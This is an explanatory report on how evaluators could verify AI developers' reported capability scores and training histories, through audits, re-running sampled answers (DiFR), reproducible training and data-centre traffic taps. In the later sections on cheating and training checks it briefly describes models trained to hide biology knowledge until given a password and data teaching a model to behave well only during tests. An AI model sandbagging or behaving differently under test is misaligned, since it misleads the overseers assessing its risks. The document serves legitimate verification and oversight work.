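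These measures would help with payment more than with access. Huawei also paid its inspectors, but it could not shut them out without risking its British business. Few AI companies face a comparable penalty for shutting evaluators out, and even governments often depend on companies' goodwill for access. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the British institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, although both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

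### Legal duties to admit auditors

Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The value of these audits will depend on how much the auditors see. An auditor who reads only policies and meeting records can confirm that a company followed its own procedures, but can't tell whether the biology score it reports is accurate. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the law will not remove the conflict of interest that those fees create.

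Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which would allow an organisation like METR to test a model without an invitation from the company.

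Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, though the wording may be broad enough to include them. It covers access to the model but not entry to the developer's offices, so the Commission could not use it to place a team beside the staff, as METR has done at Anthropic. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the Commission must protect trade secrets.

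A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A company that feared losing its most valuable secrets might still consider paying the fine.

The Act also doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, so the Commission may have trouble demanding access to a model that exists only inside a company. The four companies in METR's pilot gave METR access to such models voluntarily.

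If a model is on the European market, the Commission could demand a version without the usual safeguards and ask it the 500 biology questions. If the Commission ran the test over an API, it would have the legal right to an honest test but would still need a way to tell which model was answering.

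## Re-running a sample of a model's reported answers

One way to find out which model produced a set of test answers is to have a trusted machine repeat some of them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart propose this as a check on self-reported tests. For the biology test, it would go like this:

1. The developer commits to the model's weights, the program that runs it and every setting that affects the answers.
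2. It puts the 500 questions to the model, records the answers and commits to each question and answer separately. It then reports a score of 12%.
3. The evaluator picks a random sample of the questions.
4. The developer sends the weights, the program and the sampled records to a machine that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral data centre.
5. The machine checks these files against the commitments, repeats the sampled answers, marks them again and reports whether they agree with the record.

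The evaluator must choose the sample after the developer has made its commitments. A developer that knew which answers the machine would repeat could falsify only the others. If the developer commits to each record separately, it can reveal the 20 sampled records without revealing the other 480.

### How many answers to repeat

A model that scores 30% gets 150 of the 500 questions right. To report 12%, the developer has to turn 90 correct answers into wrong ones, so 18% of its records are false. The chance that a random sample of *k* records includes at least one false one is then about 1 − 0.82^*k*. A smaller lie is harder to catch because fewer records are false. Reporting 27% instead of 30% takes only 15 false records, or 3%.

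| Answers repeated | Chance of catching 30% reported as 12% | Chance of catching 30% reported as 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 14% |
| 10 | 86% | 26% |
| 20 | 98% | 46% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The number of questions in the test hardly affects the chance of catching a false record. If 18% of the records were false, re-running twenty answers would give the same 98% chance on a test with 50,000 questions.

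Repeating reported answers is much more informative than asking the model 20 new questions, because the evaluator knows exactly what each result should be. With a true success rate of 30%, the standard error of a score on 20 new questions is about ten percentage points, so the evaluator couldn't reliably tell 30% from 12%.

Sampling saves little on a test this small. The trusted machine could repeat all 500 answers in minutes, and since it has the weights, it could also put new secret questions to the model. Sampling becomes worthwhile when the original work was too large for the trusted machine to repeat in full. The puzzles given to the o3 preview cost an estimated $20,000 each to run, so repeating 20 of them would cost about $400,000, and repeating the whole set would cost far more. Sampling also works for records of ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a sample of customers'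 requests to confirm that the developer ran the safety filter it had promised to run.

The percentages in the table hold only if the developer can't predict the sample, the trusted machine runs the model the developer committed to, and the machine can always tell a false answer from a genuine one. The last condition is the hardest to meet because re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its original answer, even when the developer is honest.

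### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the choices. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score and needs no seed.

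Answers can still differ at temperature zero because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again leaves 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they carry out billions of additions for every token.

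The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* (2026) that servers process requests in batches, and that chips split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The answer to a biology question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

These rounding differences rarely change which token the model picks. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the pick, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling six requests a second. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, most answers differed again almost immediately.

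Exact wording is therefore a poor basis for comparison. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that when models repeated data-processing tasks 50 times, 1% to 7% of outputs didn't exactly match the most common one. At those rates, an evaluator who treated any mismatch among 20 answers as cheating would accuse an honest developer 18% to 77% of the time.

Comparing meaning instead of wording would remove most of these false alarms. In the same experiments, a language model acting as judge rated the outputs equivalent more than 99% of the time. It would probably also detect when a correct biology answer had become a wrong one, though both sides would have to trust the judge.

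The evaluator could also tolerate a few mismatches. If 2% of honest answers fail to match, the evaluator could re-run 40 answers and object only when four or more differ. It would then accuse an honest developer less than 1% of the time and still catch the developer with 90 false answers about 97% of the time. For ambiguous results, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the developer for an explanation, then re-running a larger sample.

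### DiFR: checking an answer token by token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a more precise comparison. The trusted machine reads the recorded answer instead of writing a new one, and computes which token it would have written next at each position. Because it always continues from the recorded text, one rounding difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Reading a finished answer also takes less computing time than writing one, since the machine can process many tokens at once.

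The main version, Token-DiFR, uses the seed. A common way to pick tokens is to add a random number to each token's score and take the highest total. With the same seed, the trusted machine can recreate those random numbers. It then calculates how far the recorded token falls short of its own choice:

gap = (score of own choice + *T* × its random number) − (score of recorded token + *T* × its random number)

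Here *T* is the temperature. The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, as they were over 98% of the time in the honest runs. If the machine's choice has a total of 9.31 and the recorded token has 9.30, rounding could easily explain the difference, but if the recorded token has only 4.31, something else is probably wrong. The method caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

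A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal activations, which run to thousands of numbers per token. As the model writes, the developer records these activations and compresses them into a short fingerprint. The trusted machine calculates its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This gives useful evidence even when the tokens match, but the developer has to change its software and store extra data.

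Activation-DiFR alone can't show that a model wrote a given test answer. A developer could write a false answer by hand, have the real model read it and record the resulting activations. The fingerprints would match, even though the model would never have written that answer. The biology test would therefore need Token-DiFR, whether or not it also used Activation-DiFR.

### What DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Their honest runs used different chips, numbers of chips and software. In other runs, they made one change at a time, such as compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4, compressing the model's working memory of the text to 8 bits, using the wrong seed, or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

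Their headline result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights from 300 tokens and Activation-DiFR from two. Those figures come from an overall measure of accuracy that also counts performance at high false-alarm rates. An evaluator that might accuse a company of fraud needs few false alarms, which takes more tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, near-perfect detection with under 1% false alarms took:

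| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 1,000 tokens | About 4 tokens |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | About 10,000 tokens | About 16 tokens |
| Wrong seed | About 300 tokens | Not detected with 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 tokens | Not detected with 16 tokens |

These numbers are small compared with the whole biology test, which would produce about 200,000 tokens at 400 per answer. A sample of 20 answers would produce 8,000. Token-DiFR missed the temperature change because honest runs on different chips already varied about as much. When the trusted machine had the same chips and software as the developer, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

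The evaluator also has to decide how much variation to accept. One widely used program ran the same Qwen model so differently that its honest results looked about as unusual as those produced with the compressed working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline. In a real dispute, the two sides would need to settle such questions before the test.

None of these experiments tested falsified answers. The wrong-seed test is probably the closest, because it used text that the real model could have written, but not with the declared random numbers. The mismatch was detectable after about 300 tokens, so replacing even a single 400-token biology answer might be detectable. A developer that secretly told the model to answer wrongly would face the same problem, since the trusted machine would check the answer without that instruction in the prompt.

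Multiple-choice answers are harder to check because a single letter provides only one token. A large gap between the reported letter and the machine's choice could still be convincing evidence that the answer was changed. In the honest Llama runs, all but one or two tokens in a thousand came within 0.15 of the machine's choice. At temperature zero, a gap of 5 would mean that the model assigned another letter about 150 times the probability. But if the model assigned two letters almost equal probability, a developer could switch them without leaving clear evidence.

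Token-DiFR is also harder to fool than a check on how surprising the text is on average. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average surprise matched the original's. The simpler check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

DiFR has not been tested on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues expect their approach to work there too, but the developer would have to record how the software chose each token.

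### A check on five commercial services

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which made a shared seed unnecessary, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the results with their own copies of the model at different levels of compression.

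Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, as its description suggested. Silicon Flow's matched those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

A poor match can therefore have an innocent cause, and the developer's commitments need to cover details such as the system prompt and the conversation format. The case study also relied on the companies treating these requests like any others. A dishonest company could run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for the rest.

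Honest developers also have reasons to want such checks. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went undetected for weeks, and some English prompts received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A developer that tested its model during such a fault could unknowingly report a score that was too low.

### Making answers exactly repeatable

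If the developer can remove all variation, the trusted machine only has to check whether two answers are identical. Removing it requires a recorded seed and software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever else the server is doing.

Software that makes a model's answers repeatable can be slow. Gond and colleagues found that the repeatable mode of SGLang, a popular program for running models, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. In another test, a batch of 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the requests needed a repeatable answer.

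The paper's own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at normal speed and then checks them. It regularly recomputes a short stretch of recent tokens, doing the additions in a fixed order. It keeps the tokens that match and regenerates from the first one that doesn't. In the main tests, it regenerated at most 11% of tokens, and usually far fewer. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, it was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in all but one set-up.

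Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, fixed the type of chip, the driver and the software, and rewrote some of the basic arithmetic routines. The results matched bit for bit in all 10,000 runs on NVIDIA H100 chips, and answers took about 1.8% longer. The researchers work for Eigen Labs, which sells the service. They used different software from Gond and colleagues, so the two sets of performance figures aren't directly comparable.

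No results matched between H100 chips and the older A100. The trusted machine would therefore need the same type of chip as the developer uses, which could be awkward if the developer designs its own chips. Faulty memory also caused differences until Alves and colleagues switched on error correction.

At the two speeds Gond and colleagues measured, the 500 biology answers would take about four minutes normally and eight minutes in repeatable mode. Halving the speed would matter a lot to a company serving millions of customers, but a developer could easily accept it for a test that affects whether it may release a model. Baker and colleagues also think the causes of variation can be controlled without much new research. DiFR would still be needed for answers the developer had already produced in the normal way.

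### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the trusted machine unnecessary. The developer's own computers would produce a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. Anyone could check the proof, and it wouldn't reveal the weights.

Producing such proofs takes an enormous amount of computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, the computation normally used to write one token. Baker and colleagues estimate that this is about 500,000 times as slow as running the model normally. At that rate, one chip would take about 74 days to prove the 20 sampled biology answers and about five years to prove all 500. A developer could divide the work among many chips, and one proof covering a whole finished answer might take much less computation than a separate proof for every token.

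The systems that Baker and colleagues examined in early 2025 also revealed the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. For now, a trusted machine is more practical for large models. A proof would be more attractive if two states could not agree on a machine to trust.

### Repeating the test over a public interface

An evaluator without access to the weights can repeat its test later from an ordinary customer account, but comparing the scores would reveal only large changes. If the test has 500 questions and the success rate is 30%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of almost three percentage points.

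Comparing the text is more sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues describe one method that measures how similar two sets of answers are without using the weights. Another compares each answer from the public service with about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. The second method couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit version from the original, but Token-DiFR can within a few thousand tokens.

A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was dishonest, because companies often update their products. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that public testing would help much between rival states, which would probably keep their strongest models for internal use. An evaluator might instead use an employee's account, so that its questions looked like ordinary internal work. This would work only if the developer agreed to it and did not find out which account the evaluator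 was using.

### Who sees the weights and questions

Re-running a sample of the answers keeps the model's weights secret much better than it does the test questions. The developer ran the test, so it has seen all 500 questions, and the evaluator would need new ones for the next test.

The trusted machine needs all the weights, even to repeat a single answer. It also has access to the sampled questions and answers, and any fingerprints the developer recorded. The evaluator needs only the verdict. Baker and colleagues recommend re-running the sample on technology that keeps the developer's information confidential, such as an enclave or a well-guarded site. The developer then has to trust that technology with a complete copy of its model.

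EigenAI uses enclaves to re-run challenged answers. The company running the model encrypts each request and answer and publishes the encrypted record. If someone challenges an answer, several enclaves decrypt the record, repeat the work and vote on whether the result is the same. The decryption key is split among several computers, which release their parts only to enclaves running approved software. This protects customers' requests from the people checking the work. Alves and colleagues list the company running the model as never seeing the plain text either, but it must have access to the text to run the model and encrypt the result.

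### False results that match perfectly

A developer can mislead the evaluator without falsifying any answers. If it chooses the seeds, it can ask each question several times and report a wrong answer whenever it gets one. Suppose the model gets a particular question right 60% of the time. Five attempts would produce at least one wrong answer 92% of the time, and the trusted machine would reproduce that answer. The evaluator can prevent this by supplying the seeds after the developer has committed to the weights and settings, or by requiring temperature zero.

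Repeating the entire test and reporting the worst run is less effective, because even the worst of 100 runs would typically lower the score by no more than about five points. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for all of a developer's computing, which would limit its ability to prepare false records. But a few extra runs of a small test take only minutes and would be easy to hide.

The developer could also rig the program that runs the model. Baker and colleagues warn of training code that secretly copies in finished weights instead of training a model. Similarly, a question-answering program could recognise the 500 biology questions and return stored wrong answers, which would match every time the questions were re-run. The trusted machine should therefore use a standard public program where possible, or someone should inspect the developer's code.

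When a test lets the model use tools, the trusted machine can check what the model wrote after it received a search result or an error message, but not whether the result or error was genuine. A developer that wanted a low score could make the tools fail at important moments.

An honest record can also come from a bad test. The developer may have cut answers off after 50 tokens, given the model no time to reason, or used an answer key with mistakes in it. The re-run would reproduce those faults, and the evaluator would probably miss them without also examining the settings and the marking. It would also reproduce the low score of a model trained to hide its knowledge of biology until it receives a password.

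The simplest way for a developer to cheat is to commit to a weaker model and test that one honestly. Baker and colleagues distinguish between showing that a declared computation gives the reported result and showing that the developer actually carried it out. Reproducing the reported answers is good evidence of the first. Records captured by network taps in the developer's data centre could help with the second, but a computation the developer did carry out may still have used the wrong model.

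If a model is sold to the public, the evaluator could collect its answers at temperature zero through an ordinary customer account. The trusted machine would then check them against the committed weights, much as Karvonen and colleagues checked the five commercial services. The machine would need the public service's system prompt and details of any filters. A good match would show that customers were getting the tested model, at least on that account. If the company used a stronger model only internally, there would be no public answers to compare, so the evaluator would have to look at what the company had trained.

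## Re-running parts of training to show which model was tested

A developer could train two models, one that answers 30% of the biology questions correctly and one that answers 12%, and submit only the second for testing. Re-running the answers would not expose this, because the second model really did produce them. The evaluator also needs to know where the submitted weights came from.

Training usually starts from random weights. The developer's chips calculate how each weight should change (the gradient) to reduce the model's errors on a small batch of data, adjust the weights slightly, and move on to the next batch. Each adjustment is called a step. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can resume after a fault.

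A training history consists of the checkpoints, the data in the order the model saw it, and the settings. If an evaluator can confirm that a history is true and that its last checkpoint has the same hash as the tested model, the evaluator knows which run produced the model, what data went into it and roughly how much computing it took. A model presented as the developer's flagship would look suspicious if its training took only a twentieth of the computing power the developer had available.

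### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, described the basic way to check a training history. They wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to help customers check that rented computers had done the training they paid for. Applied to a developer and an evaluator, the method goes like this:

1. The developer records the starting weights, the settings (including any random seeds) and the items of data in each batch.
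2. It saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example every 1,000 steps.
3. It hashes the training data, encrypts the whole record so that only the evaluator can read it, and publishes a signature with a date.
4. The evaluator runs a statistical test on the starting weights to see whether they look random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a verified history of its own.
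5. The evaluator picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, asks for the data used between them and checks the data against the hashes.
6. It loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps and measures how far its result is from the later checkpoint. It accepts the result if the distance is within a tolerance set beforehand.

The tolerance is necessary because the rounding differences that change a model's wording also affect its weights during training. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image-recognition model trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated one step, the new weights differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run, with the same starting weights and data order, the difference was about 96% of that distance. An evaluator can therefore compare short stretches of training quite closely,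 but repeating the entire run would give weights almost as different as those of an unrelated model.

Later research, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), showed that cheats could forge histories that the early schemes accepted.

### Logs on the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea for governments that want to check large training runs. A thief who falsely claims a model as their own wants to avoid the cost of training it, but a developer hiding a dangerous model already has the true training history and might willingly pay for a second training run to make a false history convincing.

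Shavit proposed checking the training history against records kept on the chips. Built-in software would interrupt each chip at random and save a hash of the weights to the chip's memory, on average once every ten days in Shavit's calculations. The developer would later have to produce a training history that accounted for each hash. If it had left a model out of its declarations, it would have hashes it couldn't explain.

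Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the logs and look for tampering. For an owner of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, Shavit calculated that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would take about 24,300 inspections a year, so the method suits the largest models best. Shavit did not test the design in training experiments, and many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also did not resolve how to prove that a history was the original one.

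### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on that problem and added two checks.

The first makes it hard to find a second dataset that would explain the same checkpoints. The developer hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes together with a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

seed = *H*(*H*(item 1), *H*(item 2), …, *H*(last item), chosen number)

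The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single word in one document, the seed changes. This changes the starting weights and the whole data order, so the saved checkpoints no longer match a re-run of training.

The second check uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, a number that is lower when its predictions are better:

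memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the text in question

Researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data was highest at the next checkpoint and then faded. An evaluator can therefore test whether a checkpoint was really saved just after training on the data listed before it by running the checkpoint on a sample of that data. Testing 1% of the data in every stretch took about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

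This check can't find data that the developer left out of the record, because the evaluator doesn't know what to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one stretch of training. The memorisation test did not detect it, but the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and re-running it revealed the difference. They warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection. That may be enough to teach a model to hide its knowledge of biology until it receives a password.

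The seed also requires the developer to have all its data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily for reasoning models, the model generates much of its data during training, so there is no complete dataset to hash at the start.

### Constraints on training code and data

Re-running a stretch of training shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. It doesn't show that the developer trained the model that way, because code that copies in already trained weights would also pass every re-run.

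Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-running with constraints on what counts as an acceptable history:

| Constraint | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Randomness | The starting weights and data order are verifiably random |
| Computing power | The developer had little unexplained computing with which to prepare a false record |
| Intermediate results | Gradients and activations match on re-running, as well as checkpoints |
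| Independent logs | Values recorded by chips or network equipment during the run match too |
| Normal learning | Weights change without sudden jumps, and performance improves at a plausible rate |
| Origin | Any model in large-scale use has a declared training history |

The last constraint would connect the training run to the product. An inspector could hash the weights on a server that customers use and ask the developer for the training history that ends in that hash. If there was none, the developer would have broken the rules, even if nobody could show what the model could do.

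Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer divide the training code into three parts so that the evaluator can check it. One runs the model and measures its errors, another calculates the gradient, and a third updates the weights. The evaluator's own software connects the parts and prevents each from reading anything it doesn't need. The evaluator can also replace the gradient calculation with a version it trusts, and require the update rule to be simple, for example under 10,000 characters. That leaves the first part to inspect closely. Developers heavily optimise their training code, so they might have to submit a tidy version for checking as well as the fast one they used.

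The training data needs checking because it could contain finished weights in disguise, or examples that teach the model to behave well only during tests. An evaluator could look for unusual statistics, have another AI model read the data, or ask the developer to show where a random sample came from. For synthetic data, the developer could supply the program that generated it. Legitimate but unusual data might fail some of these checks, and a supplier could have tampered with data that passes. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough. Only three of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include re-running declared work.

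### Advances since 2023

Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could reproduce a whole training run exactly, but this has since become possible. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2 and an image model across three types of NVIDIA chip. They did this by training with extra precision and recording how the chips rounded borderline numbers. *Verde* (Arun, 2025) describes software that gets identical results from different hardware by fixing the order in which numbers are added.

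Developers also want exact repeats for their own purposes, such as tracing faults, and *DASH* (2026) describes them as increasingly standard in industry. The overhead varies widely. *DASH* reports that the repeatable mode of one widely used routine can reduce speed by up to 37.9%, and that the paper's method recovers part of the loss. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a project to make an entire training run auditable, reports a cost about five times that of well-optimised software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers have also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. An evaluator could therefore re-run parts of it, although the problem of fixing the data in advance remains.

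If the developer trained in the ordinary way, the evaluator still needs to tolerate some difference between the original run and the re-run, and newer work suggests that the original tolerance was too generous. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of the distance between weights. In re-runs of 2,000-step stretches with the language model Qwen3-4B, the older comparison accepted training that had been tampered with to change particular answers, and the tampering succeeded every time, whereas the gradient comparison always blocked it. Ordinary benchmark scores hardly moved in a similar experiment, so testing the finished model would probably not have exposed the tampering.

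The rate of false alarms depends on how the evaluator sets the tolerance. In the worst case that Su and colleagues report, a tolerance set on one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest stretches of training on another. At that rate, an evaluator who re-ran 25 stretches would wrongly accuse an honest developer about 24% of the time. Setting the tolerance on the same kind of training avoided most of these false alarms. However, the language-model experiments covered fine-tuning an existing model, not the much longer process of training a leading model from scratch.

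In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether statistics about a run could replace re-running it. The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but invented runs that copied real statistics looked as normal as genuine ones, and only re-running caught them. The models had at most 500,000 weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about costs for a large model, but there is no obvious reason the statistics would be harder to copy at a larger scale.

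### The cost of repeating 1% of a run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 50 days, which is 500,000 chip-days, and divides the run into 1,000 equal segments. Repeating ten segments takes 5,000 chip-days, or 1% of the original work. A trusted cluster of 500 similar chips could repeat them in ten days. Using fewer chips would probably change the order of some additions, so the evaluator would need to either allow for small numerical differences or use software that fixes the order.

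If 300 of the segments were false, ten chosen at random would include at least one false segment about 97% of the time. If only ten were false, the chance would be about 10%. Random re-running therefore works best alongside checks that need little computing power and can be applied to every segment, such as the memorisation test. It would also make sense to always re-run the last few segments, since a little training at the end can change how a model behaves on a test.

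The developer also has to store the checkpoints. At ten terabytes each, a thousand would fill ten petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by choosing which segments to check while training is still running. The developer commits to a batch of checkpoints, a random draw selects some for checking, and the developer can delete the others.

Su and colleagues estimate that auditing 1% of a fine-tuning run in long stretches would add a computing overhead of 3.1%, and auditing 5% would add 14.3%. These figures include checking by a five-member committee. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

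### What the history says about a test score

A verified training history can help explain a score. Inside a trusted cluster, a program could search the training data for the evaluator's 500 questions and report only whether it found them. Finding them would cast doubt on a high score, though a simple search would miss reworded questions. If a biology score is suspiciously low, the program could look for examples that teach the model to answer wrongly. It might also find that the developer had removed most texts about viruses, which would be a reasonable safety measure and make the 12% score easier to believe.

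The evaluator could also test the saved checkpoints with the same questions. If the model scored 30% shortly before the end of training and 12% at the end, something in between taught it to refuse the questions, forget the answers or hide them, and the evaluator would know which part of training to examine.

The memorisation test might even reveal questions that the developer used but left out of the record, because here the evaluator knows what to look for. The evaluator could check whether the model suddenly became better at predicting the exact wording of the evaluation questions, but not of similar unused ones. Choi and colleagues tested long stretches of data, so it is unclear how well this would work for 500 short questions.

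Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a way to check for memorised text without seeing the training data. The developer commits to the weights, the evaluator then chooses some text, and the developer proves mathematically how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds. But the evaluator has to show the developer the text, and the proof doesn't establish how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues consider proofs of the full training process impractical for large language models. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network, so proving a run of 18,000 steps would take about six months.

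Even a perfect history can't reveal a model the developer never mentions. In the two-model example, the weaker model's history would be true and pass every check. To find the stronger one, the evaluator would need Shavit's chip logs or a full account of the developer's computing power.

### What the developer has to reveal

Checking a model's training history requires access to more secret material than re-running its answers does. The evaluator's machines need the training data, training code and intermediate weights, and weights from near the end of a run may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The data may also include private or licensed text.

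Jia and colleagues let the developer withhold its data until the evaluator asks for particular batches. This protects less of the data the more times training passes over it. If the evaluator re-runs 1% of each pass, the evaluator sees 1% of the data when there is only one pass, but would see about 87% over 200 passes in different random orders, as in the image experiments.

Choi and colleagues designed tests in which the evaluator receives the data, code and weights, and left how to keep these confidential to future work. Shavit had proposed that the developer first hand over only hashes, and later load the full history into a trusted cluster cut off from outside networks. The cluster would check the history, run the agreed tests on the final weights and report the results. This would also make it hard to switch models between the history check and the tests, because the tests would run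 on the final weights from the verified history.

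## Recording data centre traffic and replaying samples of it

Repeating part of a developer's work requires a computing site that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way to do it without any chip that both sides trust. Equipment at the developer's data centre would record everything that goes in and out, and the evaluator could later demand an explanation of any part of the record. The record would include the answers of any model run on the monitored machines, even one the developer had never mentioned.

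Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and published the working paper in June 2026 as a draft for experts to criticise. The paper deals with rival states that have the world's best hackers. *If you can't trust then verify*, which Cankaya reviewed, explains the design in plain language and suggests that rival companies or a government agency could also use it.

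### From the cable to the verdict

For one customer's question, the process would go like this:

1. The question reaches a group of servers over an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. The servers have no unmonitored connection to the outside.
2. The evaluator's network tap receives a copy of the traffic, cuts it into pieces, hashes each piece and sends out only the hashes. The cuts ignore where one answer ends and the next begins.
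3. The developer receives a copy of the hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic. This confirms that the tap has sent out nothing else. Both sides note when the hashes arrived.
4. The developer stores the readable traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Days or months later, the evaluator picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
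6. The developer loads that data, the weights and the settings into a sealed room of computers in the same building. The computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the model's work and apply the agreed rules.
7. If each side's computers reach the same verdict, a short message in an agreed format leaves the room. When all is well, it might contain only the hashes that the evaluator asked about. Otherwise, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

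If the data is missing or has the wrong hash, the developer has failed the check. If the repeated answer differs from the record, the developer may have lied about which model it used, but a technical fault could also cause the difference. If the computers produce conflicting results, they send no verdict out of the room, and the two sides investigate.

As with re-run test answers, the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many records there are. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all records are false.

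### Which side relies on each part

Most of the equipment belongs to one side, and the other side can check what it sends out.

| Part | What the developer relies on it for | What the evaluator relies on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters | Seeing everything the evaluator receives | Getting a true copy of the traffic |
| Evaluator's tap | Nothing, because the developer recalculates the hashes | Hashing all the traffic correctly |
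| Developer's forwarding device | Removing hidden signals from the tap's output | Nothing, because the evaluator compares what went in with what came out |
| Developer's stored record | Answering later demands | Nothing, because the hashes expose any change |
| Each side's own computers in the sealed room | Stopping secrets from leaving | Repeating the work honestly |
| Guards, cameras and sensors | Keeping the evaluator's staff and devices from taking data out | Ruling out connections that bypass the tap |

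The tap reads all the developer's traffic and could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The forwarding device removes such messages by converting the light into an electrical signal and back into new light. A splitter then returns a copy of this light to the evaluator, so the developer can't alter the hashes on their way out.

The only parts both sides need to trust are those that carry and split the light. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no electronics. Either side could also remove a splitter without warning and send it to a laboratory.

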